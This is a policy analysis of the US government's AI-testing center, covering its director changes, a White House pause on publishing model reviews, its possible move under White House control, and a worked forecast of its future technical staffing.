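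The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary" and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The timing of that review is plausible, because Raman had become director of NIST on 30 June. The claim that the appointment was always temporary is harder to check. In April, a department spokesman had called Fall "the next Director" without mentioning that he would serve only briefly.

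A third version comes from Khanna (2026), a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. Khanna wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. The evidence for this is good for Burns but thin for Fall.

Raman became acting director of the center while running the rest of NIST. He had not worked in the federal government before NIST, according to ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026). He had experience managing scientists but no obvious expertise in testing AI. His research was in microscopy, biomechanics and electronics manufacturing, MeriTalk reported.

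In July the department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". By 8 November, 16 weeks later, it had not done so, and Raman had been acting director for longer than Fall was director. The department's statement was a false signal of a quick appointment, much like the EU AI Office's expectation that it would find a lead scientific adviser within months.

### The instruction to stop publishing

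On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, names only one of those officials, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

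A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The text of the instruction doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell exactly what it covered or when it was meant to end.

The instruction came as officials grew more worried that models such as Claude Mythos Preview could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A detailed report on what a model can do might show an attacker which model to use and for what. This risk is a good reason to withhold some details, but a weaker reason to withhold overall scores, which the UK institute had published for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

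Some officials also thought the June order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. So the pause may have been partly about which officials would control AI testing.

**Objections in Congress.** In his letter of 26 June, Senator Budd argued for publication, saying that open findings help other researchers and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also pointed out that the June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and sent copies to five other senior officials. He did not send it to Fall, who was still the center's director, evidently because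 he didn't think the decision was Fall's to make.

Khanna wrote in August, after Fall had left. He asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why the center had been blocked from publishing assessments and why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

**What the center has published since.** In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the center had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad. NIST's list of the center's publications includes five items that appeared after the instruction:

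- an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on 17 July;
- a joint assessment with the UK institute of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July;
- an assessment of GLM-5.3, which its developer released in August;
- a guide to preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and testing of AI;
- draft advice on measuring "uplift", with public comments open until 22 February 2027.

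*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) contains the kind of information that the security argument seems to rule out. Kimi K3 finished the UK institute's 32-step network simulation in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The two institutes published this four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. An attacker could probably make more use of that finding than of a similar one about an American model that its developer can monitor and withdraw.

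Either the pause never applied to Chinese models or officials relaxed it within six weeks. The published record fits both an innocent and a political explanation for the difference. The innocent one is that companies share unreleased American models in confidence, while anyone can test an open-weight model. The political one is that poor results for Chinese models support the administration's policy, whereas poor results for American models could embarrass companies that the president wants to promote.

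It is also hard to say how much the public lost. The last assessment of an unreleased American model on NIST's list seems to be a joint test with Britain from when the center was the AI Safety Institute. Since then, American models have appeared mainly for comparison. CAISI (2026), for instance, rated GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The center published four model assessments in 2026, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. In its budget submission, NIST expected the same number of test reports in a year without extra money, so a forecaster who counted reports would not have detected the leadership changes.

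The one change in content, according to reports Khanna cited, was that the center dropped Chinese models' censorship and Communist Party talking points from its latest published evaluations. In his AI Action Plan, Trump had told the center to test for both and to publish the results "as appropriate".

### What a strong appointment missed

A forecaster who read the CVs of Burns and Fall in April 2026 would have learned that the Commerce Department wanted a technically serious center. That was true, and the department's budget request for 34 more posts pointed the same way. The CVs did not show whether the new director would have the four things needed to make use of that expertise:

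| What a director needs | What happened | What an outsider could have seen in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the job | Burns had four days and Fall had three months | Very little, because the department announced no end date for Fall |
| Political protection | The White House removed Burns | A lot, because his career and the dispute with Anthropic were both public |
| Control of staff | Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the center | Nothing, because the invitation became public only in October |
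| The right to publish | Officials paused the center's reports in June | Some risk, because no law protected its right to publish |

Political protection was the easiest to judge. Anyone who had followed the dispute could have guessed that a director hired from Anthropic was in danger. But the same forecaster would probably have been too confident about Fall, who had served under Trump but did not stay long or gain control over the center's reports.

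The date of Lutnick's invitation helps explain this. According to Reuters, he invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center about six months before October, around the time Burns and Fall were appointed. If that is right, Fall took over a center that two more powerful officials had already been asked to help run, and one of them later helped stop its reports.

One public clue suggested that Fall's tenure might be short. In October 2025, Trump had nominated Raman to run NIST, so Fall was likely to get a new superior within months, and new superiors often want to choose their own people. But this was weak evidence, almost as consistent with a long tenure.

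Burns's dismissal was more informative than his appointment. The people who know most about testing frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and the UK institute recruited several of its leaders from those companies. Burns lost his job in Washington within a week because he had the same background. Researchers at Anthropic now have a good reason to refuse a senior post at the center, and researchers elsewhere may wonder whether their own employer will be the next to fall out with the White House.

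Companies' documents suggest that the center has less influence than the UK institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the UK institute discovered and none that the US center discovered. The center may have found some that the companies did not disclose. Still, OpenAI publicly credited it with finding two flaws in 2025, so companies do not always keep its findings private.

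### Closer to the White House

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). That month he also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House, under Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report on 12 October. A White House official blamed "coordination problems" with the Commerce Department. Nobody disclosed their names, so outsiders can't judge how much technical expertise the center would lose.

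On 8 November, the Associated Press reported, citing two former government officials, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This supports the October story but doesn't confirm that the three had moved. The center's formal role had not changed. In NIST's description, it was still responsible for leading unclassified evaluations, and the White House science office was only one of several bodies it should coordinate with.

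It is also unclear how the center relates to the Super Intelligence Force. When the Associated Press asked about the center, the White House said that Trump had established the force and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI risks, but it did not answer the specific questions.

The case against the move is that political staff could change or suppress findings that are inconvenient for the technology industry. The June instruction supports this concern, because a White House official helped to stop the center's reports while it was still formally under the Commerce Department. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that the administration's cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. A testing center inside the White House would have even less protection from such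 cuts and outside interests.

The case for the move is that the center was too far from the people who make decisions. Amazon dealt with Bessent when it raised safety concerns about Anthropic, even though he does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). If officials make the important decisions without the center, few of them use the findings that its independence protects. Supporters also hope the move will bring more money.

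A testing body can be close to the head of government and still publish its results. Jade Leung advised the British prime minister on AI while she was the UK institute's chief technology officer, and the institute continued to publish results on American models. Her second job mainly gave the institute a way to reach the prime minister, whereas the American arrangement gives White House officials authority over the center's staff.

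The limited evidence since October slightly supports the critics. No one has shown that the White House altered a finding, and the center has published at least one guide under its new name. But it does not seem to have published an assessment of an American model, and no permanent director had been announced by early November.

There is even less sign of the promised benefits. The center's allocation had not grown by November. Trump asked his science advisers for the report on AI risks. The administration had not said who would check whether companies were keeping the safety promises they made at the White House in September, which would be an obvious job for a more prominent testing center.

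## How the signals compare across the cases

A new director was one of the least reliable signs of what the US center would do. Budget requests and computing pledges were not much better, but money already provided and completed tests were much more reliable. The table compares the main signals from the seven cases, with lead time measured from the signal to the first capacity it pointed to.

| Signal | What it suggested | What followed | Lead time | Typical error | How easily a government can produce it for show |
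|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US budget requests | A 28% cut to NIST in 2026; a center more than twice as large in 2027 | NIST's budget without earmarks rose 2%; the center still has $10 million | 15 months or more | Mistaking the White House's wishes for those of Congress | Very easily |
| Money provided (UK, 2023) | A working institute | About 250 staff by August 2025 | About a year to the first known test before release | Expecting legal powers to follow | With difficulty |
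| Pay and nationality rules (UK) | An ability to hire specialists | About 90 technical staff by August 2025 | One to two years | Overlooking them | With difficulty, because they need exemptions from normal rules |
| Announced posts (EU AI Office) | 140 staff | Just over 140 by June 2026, about half of them in enforcement | 16 to 25 months | Counting the same posts twice | Easily |
| Compute pledges (UK) | New supercomputers | Bristol's machine in 22 months; Edinburgh's cancelled, then revived | 22 months at best | Confusing a machine's size with the hours testers get | Easily |
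| Legal powers with a start date (EU AI Act) | Enforcement from August 2026 | Information requests after 22 days, but no announced evaluation or fine by early December | About two years from law to powers | Confusing a right to test with an ability to test | With difficulty |
| Deadlines in executive orders (US) | Quick action by many agencies | 71% of one order's early tasks confirmed done, but a new president revoked the order within 15 months | Three to six months | Taking prompt work as a sign of lasting work | Easily |
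| Access agreements (UK and US) | Tests before release | First known test seven to eight months after the Bletchley summit; British access interrupted in September 2026 | Seven months or more | Ignoring governments that did not sign | Easily, though repeated tests are hard to fake |
| New directors (US) | A technically serious center | One lasted four days, the next three months | Weeks | Judging the CV and not the political protection | Very easily |
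| Reported dismissals and a new name (US) | The end of testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | None | Confusing a threat or a label with the work itself | Very easily |

The last row includes a prediction that proved wrong, although it seemed safe at the time. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote that the US institute was "effectively done for", because the administration was reportedly about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The institute got a new name four months later and kept testing models.

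### Which signals predicted best

For forecasts one to two years ahead, the cases support roughly this order, from most to least reliable:

1. Completed tests of named, unreleased models.
2. Money already provided to a named body.
3. The number of people at work in the relevant unit, together with the pay and nationality rules that decide whom it can hire.
4. Legal powers that one body can use without waiting for others.
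5. Deadlines that give a named agency a defined product, which are good evidence for about six months.
6. Budget requests, advertised posts, compute pledges and newly signed access agreements.
7. Appointments of directors, and changes of name.

The order assumes that a forecaster reads each signal correctly, which can be hard even for funding. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) reported that the US center had received $55 million for fiscal 2026, but that was the minimum for all of NIST's AI work. The center's share was at most $10 million, so a forecaster who relied on the article would have overestimated its budget at least fivefold.

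Signals close to actual use, such as enacted funding, filled senior posts and completed tests, may predict better than announcements, but they clearly give less warning. A budget request appears more than a year before the staff it would pay for, while a completed test gives no warning of the capacity it demonstrates, though it helps predict whether the next test will happen.

The part about accuracy is right for most of the table, but several cases count against it:

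- Britain's £100 million was an early announcement, and it was one of the best signals in any of the cases.
- Filled senior posts were a poor guide. The EU AI Office had no lead scientific adviser for 25 months, yet its enforcement staff more than doubled. The US center filled its top job twice in one month and soon lost both directors.
- British testers examined GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks before they missed four other new models.
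- The EU's short list of national contact points was an early signal and an accurate one. It pointed to a delay in the high-risk rules a year before they were due to apply.

A better rule is to count the decisions that other people still have to make before the capacity exists. Sunak's government could expect Parliament to approve its £100 million, so few decisions remained. An American budget request still has to get through two committees, two chambers, a spending plan and a hiring process. A director can start work at once, but the president can end the job at any time. The British tests were close to use but still vulnerable, because each new model needed a new decision by a company, and the White House could influence that decision.

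This rule also explains why pay and nationality rules were good early signals. Once an agency can offer £145,000 to a candidate of almost any nationality, hiring depends mainly on whether the candidate accepts. Of the signals in these cases, pay and nationality rules come closest to being both early and reliable, although the evidence comes from one success in London and one slow start in Brussels.

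### How well budget requests predict appropriations

The center's history covers only a few budgets, but political scientists have studied the same question across decades of budgets. In *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, Kiewiet and McCubbins compared requests with final appropriations for 43 federal agencies from fiscal 1948 to 1979, using 1,230 observations. They expected a president to have more influence when he wanted to give an agency less money than Congress did.

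Their reasoning starts with the president's power to accept or reject a spending bill but not amend it. If he vetoes the bill and Congress cannot override him, the agency gets stopgap funding, usually at the previous year's level or lower. A president who wants to spend less may prefer the stopgap, so Congress has to take a veto threat from him seriously and may trim the bill. A president who wants to spend more would only hurt his own cause with a veto. Presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills in those years, none of them for spending too little.

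The data fit this account. A 1% larger request from the president was associated with an appropriation about 1% larger when he had asked for no more than Congress finally gave, but only about 0.46% larger when he had asked for more. A requested increase is therefore evidence of a larger budget, but Congress will probably provide only part of it.

These estimates imply a budget of about $17 million for the center, which requested an increase from $11 million to $27 million. This is a rough guide at best, because few agencies in the study are likely to have requested such a large increase in one year.

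The estimates fail badly on NIST's fiscal 2026 budget. The president asked for a 28% cut, a situation in which he should have had the most influence. The formula predicts a cut of about 24%, but NIST got a 2% increase, not counting earmarks. The pattern was similar for the whole Commerce Department. The House bill would have given it $10.1 billion, $2 billion more than the president wanted (Axios, 2025), and the final law provided $11.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

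One reason may be that the president never seriously threatened a veto. According to Federal Budget IQ, the White House supported the final package a day before the House voted on it, even though the package did not include the cuts he had proposed. Kiewiet and McCubbins assumed that presidents request what they really want. If a White House proposes cuts mainly to show its supporters where it stands, that assumption is wrong and the request is a much weaker signal.

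The president's budget requests may matter again after Congress has approved the money. Niskanen Center's *Who now directs spending*, an interview with the political scientist Kevin Angell about his research, describes how presidents have found ways not to spend money they never requested. Money that Congress adds against the president's wishes is therefore less secure than money he asked for. This slightly favours the center, because the administration requested the increase and would have less reason to withhold it.

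Forecasters who rely on a budget request can also get the year of spending wrong, even if they predict the amount correctly. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 funding law on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), almost four months into that fiscal year.

### What prediction markets made of the US center

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on the center's future in at least three questions. Two of those questions were almost the same but got opposite answers.

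Manifold's *Will the US AISI cease to exist under trump?* had 11 traders and resolved "yes" on 12 June 2025, days after the Commerce Department renamed the institute. Manifold's other question, *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety*, had 65 traders. A moderator resolved it "no" in January 2026 after deciding that the same renaming was a restructuring of the same organisation.

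Both decisions had good arguments behind them. One trader compared the change to taking a car apart and building a boat from the pieces, after which the car no longer exists. Another replied that much of the new center's listed work was the same safety testing as before. The traders agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about when a changed government body still counts as the same one. The person who wrote the first question admitted to a different concern, which was whether the people under Paul Christiano would still work on extreme risks from AI.

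A third question, Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase*, had much more careful criteria. It asked whether Congress would appropriate more for the institute in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025. Authorizations alone did not count, and the question's author later agreed to count funding for the institute after it was renamed as a center. In mid-2025, traders gave an increase a 26% chance. Congress again provided at most $10 million, so by these criteria the answer was no.

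According to the same question's description, Joe Biden requested $50 million for the institute for fiscal 2025. If that is right, the center got 20% of the requested amount that year, compared with 37% so far for fiscal 2027.

The traders gave the event a 26% chance and it didn't happen, but one result is very weak evidence of their skill. An event with a true chance of 60% would also fail to happen two times in five. By ordinary statistical standards, it takes about 140 resolved questions to tell whether the events that someone rates at 70% happen 70% of the time or only 60%. Nobody has asked close to that many questions about AI oversight bodies.

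The markets are more useful for learning how to write a question. A good question measures something countable, such as dollars appropriated or technical staff on a stated date, and specifies in advance what happens if the body changes its name or moves to another department. Both are realistic possibilities for the center, which has had three names in three years and whose senior officials may be moving to the White House.

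### What limits capacity most

People who want stronger AI oversight disagree about what is holding it back. Some emphasise funding, while others emphasise pay and hiring rules, legal power or independence.

**Money.** The most expensive proposal is *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. It calls for an enlarged US center that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Much of the difference from the Institute for Progress's $84 million estimate comes from the set-up cost, because the federation wants dedicated high-security computing facilities. Even the low end of its annual range is nearly seven times the center's current funding.

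The US case strongly supports this argument. The UK institute has about eight times the US center's budget, more than 100 technical staff and a longer public list of flaws found in American models. Congress can also fund AI-related work when it wants to, as it did with the Bureau of Industry and Security's $235 million for fiscal 2026. The EU AI Office is evidence against the argument, because it had money from the start and still took up to two years to fill its posts.

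**Pay and hiring rules** explain that slow start better, and Lawrence and colleagues also blame a shortage of technical staff in their study of early US orders. But flexible hiring rules would do little for the US center on its present budget, since it could not afford many more people.

Legal power matters most in Britain, whose AI institute has staff, money and the prime minister's attention but could not require access to four new models in September 2026. Law alone is not a reliable signal, though, because the EU has legal power and the Commission had not announced an evaluation by early December. A government can also act without a law written for AI, as the US did when it restricted two Anthropic models.

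**Independence** can mean independence from companies or from politicians, and people often confuse the two. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose, and proposes a body to accredit and fund outside evaluators. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the US center is losing its independence from politicians. The instruction to stop publishing model reviews supports that fear, though the UK institute's closeness to the prime minister has not had the same effect.

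Much of this disagreement arises because people are describing different bodies. Money limits the US center most, followed closely by political control. The EU AI Office mainly lacks technical staff, and the UK institute lacks legal power. A forecaster should look for signals about whatever a particular body lacks. Another £50 million for the UK institute would be weak evidence about whether it can demand access to a model, while the same sum would transform the US center.

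Supporters of funding and supporters of legislation still disagree about which should come first. Supporters of funding can argue that a body needs good testers before a law is worth having, because it could not use its powers without them. Supporters of legislation can reply that a voluntary tester has to keep companies happy from its first day and may never become a regulator. Britain's institute fits the first view, since it gave companies useful results years before any law, while the September interruption fits the second. Neither example settles the matter, and a government could avoid the choice by doing both at once.

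### Why the signals should not be added up

It is tempting to count encouraging signals and become more confident with each one. That would have misled forecasters several times, for three reasons.

Signals often share a cause. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability alarmed officials in April 2026, and the next few months brought an executive order, a bill to write the US center into law, hearings about its budget and an EU exchange about staffing. Many of these were reactions to that one model rather than separate pieces of evidence, so several could weaken together if the alarm faded.

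One missing part can also block the rest, as the UK institute found when it paused its riskiest cyber tests in August 2026.

A change of government can reverse several signals at once. Within weeks of Donald Trump's return in January 2025, he had revoked Biden's AI order, the US institute's director had left, and newspapers were reporting mass dismissals at the institute's parent agency. A forecaster who had treated the order, the director and the staff as independent signals would have been far too confident. Britain changed its governing party in 2024 and its prime minister again in 2026, yet its own institute kept growing. An election therefore justifies wider uncertainty, but not an automatic forecast of lost capacity.

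Shared causes can raise the chance of success as well as lower it. Suppose each of the six parts of oversight capacity has an 80% chance of being in place in two years. The chance of having all six would be only 26% if they were independent, but 80% if one political decision settled them all. The chance for a real body lies somewhere between these figures, so a forecaster has to judge how closely the parts depend on the same people and events.

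It helps to group signals by cause, give full weight to the strongest in each group, and count the others at half weight or less. The forecaster should then check separately whether any essential part of oversight capacity is missing, because good signals about the other parts can't make up for it.

These comparisons are limited because they rest on only seven cases, which involve just three main bodies and overlap. The White House's request to withhold models, for example, is part of both the American and British cases. Even if the cases were independent, a signal that was right in five out of seven could have a true success rate anywhere from 29% to 96%. Knowing the outcome also makes it easier to explain why a signal worked. The ranking above is best treated as a starting point that new cases could change.

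Officials can also aim to raise whatever outsiders count. The US center, for example, could double its number of published test reports by splitting each evaluation in two. This can happen without bad faith, since managers usually work towards the numbers their superiors watch.

Pairing measures makes it harder for officials to improve a measure without improving oversight capacity. A forecaster might track the number of reports alongside the computing budget per model, or headcount alongside departures. Forecasters should also change the pairs from time to time, because officials have the most reason to improve the measures everyone knows about.

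### A worked forecast for the US center

The question is whether the US center will have at least 50 technical staff on 31 December 2027. Technical staff are people who mainly design, run or analyse tests of AI models or write technical standards. They must be employees of the center or assigned to it full-time. Contractors don't count. If the center changes its name or moves, the count will cover the people who do the work it does now.

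The center doesn't seem to publish a headcount, so this estimate relies on its budget. $10 million pays for 28 people at the Institute for Progress's cost of about $350,000 a person, or about 38 at the lower salaries NIST has budgeted for its new posts. Some of these people do administrative work, so the center probably has between 20 and 35 technical staff and needs at least 15 more in under 13 months.

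The UK institute grew faster than that, but with far more money. The EU AI Office planned to add 35 people by the end of 2025 but achieved only 43% of that. A starting probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, seems reasonable before considering any news specific to the center.

**Four signals.** The percentages in this table are judgements. There is no set of past cases from which anyone could measure them.

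| Signal | Chance of seeing it if the center reaches 50 | Chance of seeing it if the center does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The administration requests $27 million and 34 new posts | 90% | 45% | 2.0 |
| A House committee votes 29–0 to write the center into law | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Congress has enacted no increase by early December 2026 | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
| The center has no permanent director, and staff are leaving | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

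The request gets the highest ratio because the center could hardly reach 50 without more money and the 34 posts are specific. It doesn't get more than 2 because requested increases often shrink or arrive late. The vote shows that both parties want the center to exist, but the bill provides no money and, as Roll Call reported, the committee kept a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

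The lack of an enacted increase is only mildly bad news, since Congress is late with almost every agency's budget. The leadership signal is worse, because a center without a permanent director will find it harder to recruit, and each departure means another person to hire. ABC News reported in November that the center had "experienced departures", and Reuters had already reported the planned move of three senior officials.

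NIST also has a page called *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, which invites AI experts to consider federal jobs and guest research posts. The table omits it because an agency can publish such a page even if it has no money for salaries, so the page's ratio would be close to 1.

Multiplying the four ratios gives 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.67 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the ratios are taken at face value, the favorable and unfavorable signals cancel out and the probability stays at 20%.

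But the request and the committee vote overlap, because they reflect the same broad support for the center in Washington. Counting the vote at half weight means taking the square root of its ratio, which reduces the ratio from 1.5 to about 1.22. The two negative signals have mostly separate causes, so they keep their full weight. The product falls to 0.82, the odds become 0.20 to 1, and the probability is 17%.

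The answer depends heavily on some of the assumptions and hardly at all on others:

| Change to the assumptions | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| No correction for overlap | 20% |
| Starting probability of 10% | 8% |
| Starting probability of 50%, because the center already has about 40 technical staff | 45% |
| The leadership signal carries no information (ratio of 1) | 29% |
| The leadership signal is twice as strong (ratio of 0.25) | 9% |

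The center's current size matters most to the forecast, so a reliable headcount would improve the forecast more than further argument about the ratios. A member of Congress could ask the Commerce Department for that number.

Suppose Congress enacts the full $27 million by the end of March 2027. A forecaster might expect that in 80% of the cases where the center reaches 50 and in 20% of the cases where it doesn't, a ratio of 4. The enacted money would replace the request, the committee vote and the delay as evidence, because those only helped predict whether Congress would provide it. With the leadership signal still at 0.5, the probability of reaching 50 would rise to 33%. Without the increase, it would fall to about 3%.

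It would stay as low as 33% because, if the money became available in mid-May, the center would have only about seven months to hire. The EU AI Office filled 31% of its new posts in its first seven months, and at that rate the center would fill 10 or 11 of its 34. It would then probably have 30 to 46 technical staff, even if nobody left. To do better, NIST would have to start recruiting before the increase arrived, perhaps with flexible research money.

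Given these two figures, the original forecast of 17% makes sense only if the chance of the full increase by March is about 46%. That looks too optimistic, because the committees did not produce the Senate bill until six weeks into the fiscal year, and Congress has tended to grant this kind of request only in part. With a 30% chance of the full increase, the forecast would be 12%. This calculation ignores a partial increase, which would raise the figure slightly, so a final forecast of about 15% is reasonable.

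The forecast should change quickly in 2027. An increase enacted in the spring would roughly double the probability, and a permanent director with clear White House support would raise it further. If NIST has advertised no technical posts at the center by the end of August, too little time will remain to recruit, and the probability should drop to 2% or 3% unless a new headcount shows that the center was already close to 50.
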